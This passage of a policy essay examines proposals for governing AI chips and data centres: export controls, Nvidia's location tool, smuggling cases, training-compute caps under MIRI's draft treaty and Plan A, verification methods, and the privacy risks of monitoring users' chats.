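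Nvidia itself then weakened the objection. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool runs on the customer's servers and sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will establish location during a government audit.

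TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, though it has announced no penalties. Even if each chip were equivalent to several H100s, together they would make up only a few percent of the world's stock. The location of a rack of servers reveals little about any individual, but Nvidia, a private American company, would hold a live inventory of its foreign customers' equipment, which those customers may not want it to have.

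Location checks are the mildest form of on-chip control. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips with physical limits on their connections to other chips, which would make it harder to link enough of them for a large training run, and hardware that an authority could disable remotely. Another proposal would require several parties to consent before a risky run could start. Alexander concedes that the technology for Plan A's shared off switch might not be ready in time and that cruder switches may be needed until it is. Checking what a chip is computing is a separate, harder problem.

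A remote switch needs little surveillance, but it gives its holder a great deal of power. The holder, or a hacker who steals the keys, can stop a hospital's chips as easily as a secret laboratory's. Foreign buyers would have to consider whether Washington might use the switch in a trade dispute. We can therefore infer little from Nvidia's retreat on location tracking about whether a remote switch would be safe, even if it proved feasible.

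### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies have similar duties and must keep their stock secure. He thinks most people outside the trade hardly notice these rules, and that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and bigger companies make them. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14, but he acknowledges that the rules burden doctors and patients, who fill in forms, argue with pharmacists, miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages.

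Alexander compares the chip rules to medicine rules to make them look ordinary, but someone who worries about surveillance might reply that the medicine rules already go too far. By his own description, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the system keeps records of individual patients and the drugs they take. Plan A has no equivalent for chips, since its chain of registration ends at the data centre. The chip rules would therefore be less intrusive in this respect, unless governments made data centres report their users as pharmacies report patients.

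Chips also have many more uses than a sedative, and they run for years, whereas a tablet is used once. An authority that cares how a chip is used therefore has to keep tracking it. Under the November rule, for example, a foreign data centre that starts renting more than the permitted amount to restricted companies needs a licence, even though the chips arrived legally. Plan A would also need the United States and China to trust each other's registers, a problem that a domestic medicine regulator doesn't have.

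Alexander estimates that red tape under Plan A would make the chip industry about as annoying to work in as the 95th percentile of American industries, up from about the 50th. This is a rough estimate based on three opinions listed in his footnote. He guessed a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th, a chip expert he consulted guessed the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable estimated the 60th to the 97th. All three expected the burden to rise substantially, but the increases range from 35 to 75 points, and none came from a measured index of regulation.

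The percentile also measures how much trouble rules cause for chip companies, which is the wrong measure for an argument about dystopia. An industry can face a lot of paperwork without any loss of privacy for the public, and it can give the police a list of its customers at almost no cost to itself. Alexander's figure is more useful as a guide to prices. He guesses that compliance would make AI chips a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by about 30% a year.

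### Old chips, smuggled chips and new factories

Controls on chips leaving the factory can't stop those that have already left, so the November rule also applies to data centres already using them. Foreign data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on companies that want to buy the next generation of chips, but has much less effect on those that already have all the chips they need. The problem shrinks as old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, but chips sold before any register existed would be missing from it for years.

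Smuggling is harder to measure because the public figures come from cases that investigators found. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that officials counted 17 defendants in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one case, federal authorities arrested a Californian company owner over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals above $100 million each.

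The largest allegation against a single company concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud firm. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that it had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and officials had announced no charges when they confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026. At Alexander's price, $2 billion would buy up to 50,000 H100s, which is a tiny share of the world's stock but enough for a useful cluster, with a quarter as many chips as the leading machine of March 2025.

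The case also shows that sales controls can work so slowly that a training run could finish long before they take effect. The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site that June. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month. Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary still kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had official permission for shipments to Megaspeed.

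Enforcement can improve without more monitoring. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines their information brings in, though it still needed the House's approval. An employee who reports a false customer gives investigators a lead without exposing honest buyers to further checks. Prosecutors do still gather information about other people. They subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* notes that such subpoenas can yield information on firms and individuals who are not under investigation.

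New manufacturers could do more lasting damage to the system than smugglers. American rules give little control over chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China, and each refused licence gives Chinese customers another reason to buy them. Sastry and colleagues list this pressure to decouple as a risk of compute governance. The Match Act would move the control a step up the supply chain, to the machines that new factories need. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the limits abroad, and companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines already in China. ASML still expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the restrictions would be costly for an ally's most important technology company.

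Plan A would instead bring Chinese manufacturers into the agreement, so Huawei and SMIC would be regulated alongside Nvidia and TSMC. Countries that hadn't joined would struggle to start an advanced chip industry without Dutch or Japanese equipment. This would make the control more durable than an American export ban, but the plan depends on China admitting inspectors to factories that it now regards as a defence against American pressure.

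### How invasive is control at this point?

A rule on making and selling AI chips directly covers few parties, including a handful of designers and manufacturers, the large cloud companies, and an uncertain number of smaller buyers. Customer checks also cover data centre tenants, and the November rule applies those checks worldwide. The rules don't cover ordinary people unless the government extends them to consumer chips or demands lists of a data centre's individual users.

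Inspectors look at orders, corporate ownership, chip performance, site security and location, almost all of which is commercial information. The January rule's limit on transferring model weights goes somewhat further, because it regulates what companies make with the chips as well as who has them.

The checks vary in frequency. A laboratory tests each shipment once, American recipients in the five diversion-prone countries trigger monthly reports, and Nvidia's tool can send data continuously. More frequent checks would catch a diverted chip sooner but would also give somebody a permanent view of a company's equipment.

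The government can already refuse a company a licence, cut it off from future chips or prosecute it. Tom's Hardware reports that the Californian defendant faces up to 20 years in prison. Officials may also punish whole countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. A remote switch would let them shut down a data centre without sending anyone there.

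## Data centres and caps on frontier training

An authority can know where every AI chip is without knowing what the chips are being used for. To enforce a training cap, someone has to find out how much compute each training run used and whether developers carried out any runs in secret.

Most proposals follow roughly the same steps. The government finds the large data centres and makes their owners register. Operators report every job above a certain size. Inspectors then check that the jobs match the reports and that the remaining chips are running only finished models. Cloud companies can do part of this work for the government.

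### Finding the sites

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tips from insiders and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites.

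Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also think old chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

The simplest way for inspectors to check a site they know about is to visit it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure no one removes any. Governments could start doing this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. A count reveals the size of a company's operation, which may be a trade secret, but nothing about its models or customers. It also can't show whether the chips are being used for training.

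### What cloud companies can report

A cloud company can calculate the maximum computation a customer's training run could have used, without looking at any code, by multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' top speed. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, for example, can't have used more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The true figure is probably less than half of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An inspector can compare this maximum with the developer's own report.

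American policy briefly relied on duties of this kind. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It also directed the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

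Providers can also withhold access until they have confirmed a developer's notice to its government, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's system. Both checks have gaps. A developer can rent half its chips from Amazon and half from Microsoft, so a central authority has to add up the reports and work out which customers belong to the same company. Google and xAI train models on hardware they own, so one company would supply both figures the inspector wants to compare. In these cases the inspector needs evidence from the machines or the staff.

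### Telling training from inference

Network traffic provides some evidence of whether a data centre is training a model or running inference. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. During inference, a much smaller group of chips can answer a request by itself, and the data going in and out is mostly text.

An authority could use this difference to make training impractical at sites permitted only to run inference. If it limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes per second, there would still be plenty of room for text, but a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. A large training run needs many thousands of updates. However, developers have found ways to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges, so it is uncertain how much a traffic limit would slow illegal training.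 The limit would also hinder legitimate services that handle video.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how a state could catch a rival determined to cheat. The working paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It distinguishes two tasks for inspectors: checking that the work a developer declares matches its description, and ruling out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

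Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence, which they call "layers" of verification. Security features built into chips could log what the chips run. Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could be enough to verify compliance, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

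The layers are at different stages of development. A government could set up a whistleblower programme now, but its value would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Monitoring built into chips could leave the smallest margin of error, but it has unsolved technical problems, and owners might have to replace insecure chips. Network devices and sensors could work with some existing chips. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get round all the hardware layers until much more research is done.

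Inspectors could check a training run by repeating only a small part of it. Suppose a developer records a run in 100,000 segments and falsifies 1,000 of them. An inspector who re-runs 500 segments chosen at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one false segment, using about 0.5% of the original run's computation. The developer will worry that the inspector could steal its code or data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore suggests running the checks in a special data centre that both sides have verified and that keeps the underlying information secret. The paper estimates that with this and purpose-built monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres, states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

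Alexander is more optimistic and expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The think tank IFP recommends that the American government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. Estimates of one year or five are educated guesses until someone builds such a site and tests it by attacking it.

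### MIRI's low cap

The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs, partly to enforce the draft's separate limits on research. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access.

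Scher and colleagues propose a cap lower than the compute used to train some models already in use. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

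If somebody has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when it runs, governments have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. A strict cap imposed early could therefore spare ordinary users some monitoring later, but it would bring many more developers under inspection now.

### How many chips each threshold covers

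Converting thresholds into chips shows who would be affected. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates a total processing performance of 790 million with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 per chip. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, each H100 therefore performs about 988 trillion operations per second, or close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

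Chips never sustain their top speed during training, so assume that they reach 40% of it. The time for a run is then

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of H100s × 0.4 × 10¹⁵).

Sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. The table also includes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The rental price is a round number chosen for illustration.

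| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in one year | Time on 16 H100s | Cost at $2 per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | 18 days | $14,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 5 years | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 50 years | $14 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 2,500 years | $700 million |

A cap at the level of Grok 4 would affect only the few companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. They would probably want to finish in less than a year, and a three-month run would take about 160,000 H100s. MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect start-ups, well-funded university groups and many companies outside the AI industry. A researcher with a modest grant could cross MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast, would halve the times and costs.

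The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is stricter still. It equals two standard servers with eight H100s each, which Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000 in 2025. A single eight-chip server from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation would exceed it. Nobody has published a count of the places that hold more than 16 H100-equivalents. If the five largest cloud companies own 71% of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 5.8 million could fill at most about 360,000 places of that size. The real number must be much lower, because many owners have large clusters, but it is probably at least in the thousands. Epoch AI's list of 99 large sites would therefore be only a starting point for MIRI's inspectors.

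The chip limit also fails to enforce the monitoring threshold. Someone with 16 H100s may legally keep them outside a monitored site, yet can use them to pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks. Inspectors would have to either trust such owners to ask for approval or check on them too.

Baker and colleagues deliberately leave smaller projects alone. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's cap. Most of the runs MIRI wants to monitor are therefore smaller than those Baker and colleagues designed their methods for. Inspectors could use some of the same tools on small clusters, but they would need them in many more places and would have less time to notice a violation, since a thousand H100s can pass 10²² FLOP in seven hours.

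### Plan A's rising ceiling

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan would also begin by stopping new training worldwide. Countries would declare their computing infrastructure, and a system would probably allow chips to run only inference. After long negotiations, companies would resume training under rules that the United States and China enforced jointly.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would trace existing chips through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips this way. Owners would have to move these chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which auditors from the other country could inspect. New chips would go straight from the factory to a whitesite.

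*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out rules under which every data centre that hosts AI chips would have to register, accept inspections and meet a high standard of protection against hackers. Those that train models would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Universities and rival companies could then check the database for suspicious figures, so the public would not depend entirely on government inspectors.

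Plan A limits what models can do, whereas MIRI's cap is a fixed amount of compute. Under Plan A, both countries would raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans while researchers and AI systems worked on making more powerful AI safe. MIRI would keep its halt in place for decades if necessary. Plan A doubts that a deal could last that long, and Alexander points to nuclear agreements that collapsed, including one with Iran that lasted barely two years.

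A ceiling on capability is harder to enforce than a compute cap. An auditor can calculate FLOP from chips and hours, but has to judge capability from tests, and experts may disagree about what the results mean. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while people use them. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators see no need for one, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still considered the loose version better than no deal.

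Plan A relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" in case the agreement collapses. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the other's army. Plan A expects both countries to destroy their chips rather than let a rival capture them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this threat would stop cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear might keep the United States from destroying a Chinese data centre that had broken the rules, since China could then destroy American ones. Governments might therefore fail to act on violations even if inspectors found every one.

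### Ways around a cap

Plan A's inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, which would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If one government controlled all 300,000 and could use them together, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks and exceed MIRI's cap in under two and a half hours.

Plan A accepts this risk because, by its calculations, a hidden project of that size would still need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. MIRI's draft leaves much less room for error, because a tiny fraction of the missing chips could complete the training runs it aims to prevent.

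A low cap also makes violators harder to detect from outside. The leading supercomputer of March 2025 used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 40,000 H100s would draw 60 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. The 80 H100s that can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would draw 120 kilowatts, no more than many commercial buildings.

Operators can also hide illegal work in known data centres. If auditors can account for only 99% of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% equals 1,000 chips. Those chips would take about 40 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4, but only a month to exceed MIRI's cap.

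Developers might also split a run between sites. Five groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year without any group breaking the chip limit, if they could exchange updates efficiently over the internet. The largest decentralised run that Alexander mentions reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. If frontier scale means 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that run used 5 × 10²³, or half of MIRI's cap. Decentralised training is therefore no threat yet to a cap on the largest models, but it has already come close to the level that MIRI would forbid. A developer could also train a model to just below the limit, save the weights and continue later under another name. To prevent this, the law has to count all the compute used to train a model, including earlier runs, and inspectors have to trace where its starting weights came from.

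Some improvements don't require a large training run. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each answer, and Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign that this could weaken their agreement. The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers and then adjusts its weights to favour the good ones. Most of that work is inference, so a site could produce the answers legally and send them elsewhere for a much smaller amount of training.

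Distillation (training one model on another's answers) raises a similar problem. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* reports that Chinese companies have used American models to generate training data. A cap that counts only the new model's training run leaves out the compute used to train the model that produced the answers. The law could count both, but the authority would then have to know which answers the developer had used. To stop distillation, a provider would have to look for suspicious patterns in its customers' requests, which would bring monitoring closer to ordinary users.

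Even perfect verification can't show that a compute threshold is set at the right level. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a model stayed below the threshold without showing that the model was safe. A fixed cap also becomes less protective as training methods improve. Governments could lower it, but the number of people under inspection would then grow quickly, as the table shows.

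### How invasive would a training cap be?

A cap at the level of Grok 4 directly covers perhaps a few dozen developers and the companies that own large data centres. Plan A would register every data centre with AI chips, including those that never train a model, but its heavier duties would fall on a small group. It predicts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute in 2035. MIRI's draft would cover far more people, because universities and medium-sized businesses can own 17 chips or train a model with 10²² FLOP.

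To enforce a simple compute cap, inspectors mainly need to know how many chips a developer used and for how long. To prove that the developer told the truth, they need further evidence, including access to code, training data and records of what the chips did. Companies guard this information closely, though it usually reveals little about members of the public. The privacy risk to the public is greater when inspectors monitor inference, because devices that copy network traffic may pick up users' conversations.

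Cloud companies could file one report for each large job, while cameras, power meters and network devices would run all the time. MIRI's inspectors would have continuing access to monitored sites until better technology replaced some of their visits. Constantly monitoring a warehouse full of servers is less intrusive than monitoring a home, but the people running the monitoring could easily extend it to other purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and restrict what the monitoring devices can collect.

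Within one country, an authority could enforce a cap with fines, licences and orders to cloud companies to cut off a customer. The international proposals go much further. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions but would let governments disrupt a project they couldn't otherwise stop, and Plan A depends on the threat of destroying entire data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action through monitoring equipment, so that no single government could misuse it.

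Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. A reader who doubts it would have much less reason to accept inspectors in a university's server room, but might still accept them at the few sites that can train a frontier model.

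## What control of data centres lets governments see

A data centre that serves a popular AI model has one owner and may have millions of users. To check that its chips aren't secretly training a new model, inspectors may put equipment on the cables that carry users' questions and the model's answers. A rule that regulates only a few companies could then expose the conversations of almost everyone who uses AI.

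### Cutting people off and watching them

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two powers that a state can gain by controlling the hub of a network. The state can cut others off from the hub or watch what they send through it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, respectively.

Banks arrange international payments through the messaging system of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, and governments have used it both to monitor payments and to cut banks off. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Unlike those banks, which knew immediately that they had lost access, people whose payments the Treasury examined had no way of knowing.

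Controls on chip sales mostly work by cutting buyers off. Private messages don't pass through a chip factory, so a government that controls one can refuse customers but can't learn much about the public. A government that controls a data centre running models can both cut users off and learn about them. These data centres have few owners, which makes it easier to enforce a training cap but also easier to watch users.

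### The case against Plan A's monitoring

In July 2026 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued that Plan A's monitoring would make mass surveillance easy. The first premise is that nearly all AI use would run on monitored sites. Plan A would put AI chips in licensed data centres and ban new open-weight models, so anyone who wanted an up-to-date model would have to use an inspected site. Plan A also expects most of the economy to depend on AI, so the traffic would include business advice, engineering designs and the strategies of political candidates.

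This premise depends on that forecast. If AI remains one tool among many, the monitored traffic would reveal less about people's lives. People could also keep running the open-weight models they already had, though these would fall further behind each year.

The next premise is that governments would have physical access to the traffic. 1a3orn says they could read it as plain text through optical taps, which divert part of the light in a fibre-optic cable to copy the data. A contributor to the plan's verification proposals has agreed that one method of checking this traffic might leak developers' secrets and users' information, and wants more research on how to limit this.

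Plan A does promise some privacy through zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't store users' requests or the model's answers. 1a3orn objects that the promise covers very little of the world's AI compute, and gives these worldwide caps:

| Retention rule | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
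| No such guarantee | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The middle category presumably means that providers would keep some requests and delete the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, did not dispute the figures when he replied to 1a3orn.

Chips protected by either a full or a probabilistic guarantee would be a tiny share of the compute that Plan A expects. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes the plan's American limit for 2032, which is 5 billion H100-equivalents. The chips with a full guarantee would equal one 50,000th of that limit, and those with a probabilistic guarantee would equal 2%. The largest cap is 20 times the limit, so it seems meant for a later and bigger industry. If the limit rose fourfold each year, as the plan allows, the American limit alone would pass 100 billion in 2035.

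A small share of computing could still handle many ordinary conversations. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights to process each token (word fragment), which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed could then process 500 tokens per second, and 100,000 of them could process about 4.3 trillion a day. That is about 4,300 tokens a day for each of a billion people, or roughly 3,000 words of input and output combined.

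These inputs are only illustrative, but they suggest that the fully protected chips could give a large part of humanity a short daily chat with a fairly modest model. They could not run AI agents that work for hours on somebody's accounts or legal case. 1a3orn similarly says that only comparatively stupid AIs would get the full guarantee. The most revealing work would probably go to the stronger models, where the guarantee is weak or absent.

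1a3orn's last premise is that governments could drop zero data retention and keep the rest of Plan A. He calls the privacy guarantee "a hope, which is not a plan". Plan A contains elaborate threats to stop the United States or China from leaving the chip agreement, but he found no comparable penalty for reading users' chats.

Another participant in the debate asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than to the same plan without zero data retention. Each government has a strong reason to check that its rival isn't training forbidden models, but little reason to protect the rival's citizens from their own government. Enforcement could therefore work as both governments intended while the privacy rules failed.

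### Would the alternatives be worse?

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be an even greater danger under the main alternatives to Plan A. He expected Plan A to produce more frontier companies in more countries and to let the public see how developers train and regulate their models. Both would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. He granted that the United States and China might start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought every other proposal had the same weakness.

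He made an exception for Plan S, a nearly complete pause in AI progress. But Plan S might not be less intrusive. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that slowing research tenfold would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance", because officials would have to enforce an unclear boundary between legitimate and forbidden work.

A larger number of companies protects users from a single dominant firm, but does less to protect them from a government that inspects every firm. If officials had a tap at each site, they could read traffic from ten companies as well as from two. Spreading providers across more countries would help more, because a user could choose one abroad. A defender of the plan suggested that European governments would want to use a shared AI system for state secrets and would audit one another to prevent spying, which might protect private customers too. 1a3orn doubted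 that Europe would extend that protection to foreign citizens.

Foreign providers may also be unable to serve all American users. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander admits that when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they comply. Some people would get round the block with a virtual private network, which hides their location, but he thinks only the technically skilled could do this.

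Kokotajlo conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with far more zero-retention computing. If he is right, the tight caps aren't technically necessary, and governments could raise them a great deal. They would still need to rule out secret training on the additional chips, preferably without reading anybody's messages. Governments could also abandon a more generous guarantee just as easily later.

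### What providers already keep

Plan A's defenders also point out that hosted chats are hardly private today. A provider has to process each request in readable form and usually stores it.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six AI developers. It found that developers may collect and train on the health and biometric information people disclose in chats, and that four of the six appear to train on children's chats. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports on a later study, which found that all the providers could have people open users' conversations, for example to investigate abuse or check quality. Only Google's Gemini warned users of this prominently in the product. When users agreed to let one company train on their chats, it kept the chats for five years instead of 30 days, unless the users deleted them.

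Providers can keep some data after a user deletes a chat. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that chats seen by a reviewer can remain for up to three years after deletion, and that safety scores may remain for seven. Some providers also have a commercial reason to keep more. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. These advertisements can draw on past chats if the user has turned on the memory feature.

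Courts can order companies to hand over data they store. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Loeb & Loeb, predicts that American law will do little to protect prompts from compelled disclosure. It calls prompts "conversations with ourselves" because people write them less cautiously than they would an email. It adds that even a model on someone's own computer may rely on outside services for search or payments, and that each interaction with them leaves a log. Running a model at home therefore gives less privacy if the model acts as an agent online.

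In 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, whose chats it doesn't store. A court can suspend a promise to delete chats, so an agreement not to store them at all gives customers stronger protection.

Alexander's main example of monitoring that already happens comes from Canada, where a mass shooter killed eight people in February 2026. According to an account he quotes, OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts describing gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided the posts didn't meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan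 Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should report harmful content to the police.

Alexander concludes that government monitoring of chats is already the status quo. The case supports part of this claim. OpenAI staff could see and discuss the posts, and the company alone decided whether to tell the police. It chose not to, so the case is evidence of monitoring by a private company, not of routine access by the state. The minister's response shows how company monitoring might lead to state access, since a government can press a provider to lower its threshold for reporting without installing any equipment.

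According to one participant in the debate over Plan A, an American official who wants somebody's chats now has to demand stored records from a company and give a reason, which the company can challenge. An official without good grounds would have to lie to a third party. If Plan A gave the government its own access to the hardware, officials might be able to read chats without the company's help or even its knowledge.

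Even apart from the small caps, Alexander is too optimistic in arguing that Plan A's zero data retention would end monitoring like OpenAI's. A provider can scan each message as it arrives, alert its staff to a few and store none of the others. Zero data retention prevents anyone from searching old conversations, but it doesn't stop the provider, or someone tapping the cable, from reading new ones.

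### Checking the chips without reading the chats

Engineers are working on checks that would let inspectors rule out secret training without seeing what users write. The least revealing is a bandwidth limit, which caps each rack's data traffic and is meant to make training impractical. Inspectors need to know only that the limiter works, but they can't use it to tell which model is running.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference on real AI chips. The engineering firm Amodo has also built a prototype limiter. Neither shows what a determined cheat could do. One training method compresses the updates 146-fold and sends them only once every 30 steps. If the model had a trillion weights, each step took ten seconds and the limit was 10 megabytes per second, a rack using this method would compute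 for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the compressed update.

Limiting bandwidth slows training roughly tenfold, which may not be enough. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found, or about 66 times as many as would stay hidden. If all the known chips were secretly used for training at a tenth of their normal speed, they could still do more than six times as much training as the hidden ones. Governments would probably have to combine bandwidth limits with another measure, such as regularly wiping the chips' memory so that training progress can't build up. In Amodo's first test, a wipe appears to have taken about 24 hours per rack and missed over 100 terabytes.

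Other methods can confirm that a site is running an approved model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would calculate a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the data. Nobody can practically reconstruct a conversation from a good hash, but if the operator later changed one word of the record, the hash would no longer match.

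The check would then work as follows:

1. The inspector receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the original data.
2. The inspector picks some fingerprints at random and asks for the matching records.
3. The operator sends those records to a sealed facility, which confirms that they match.
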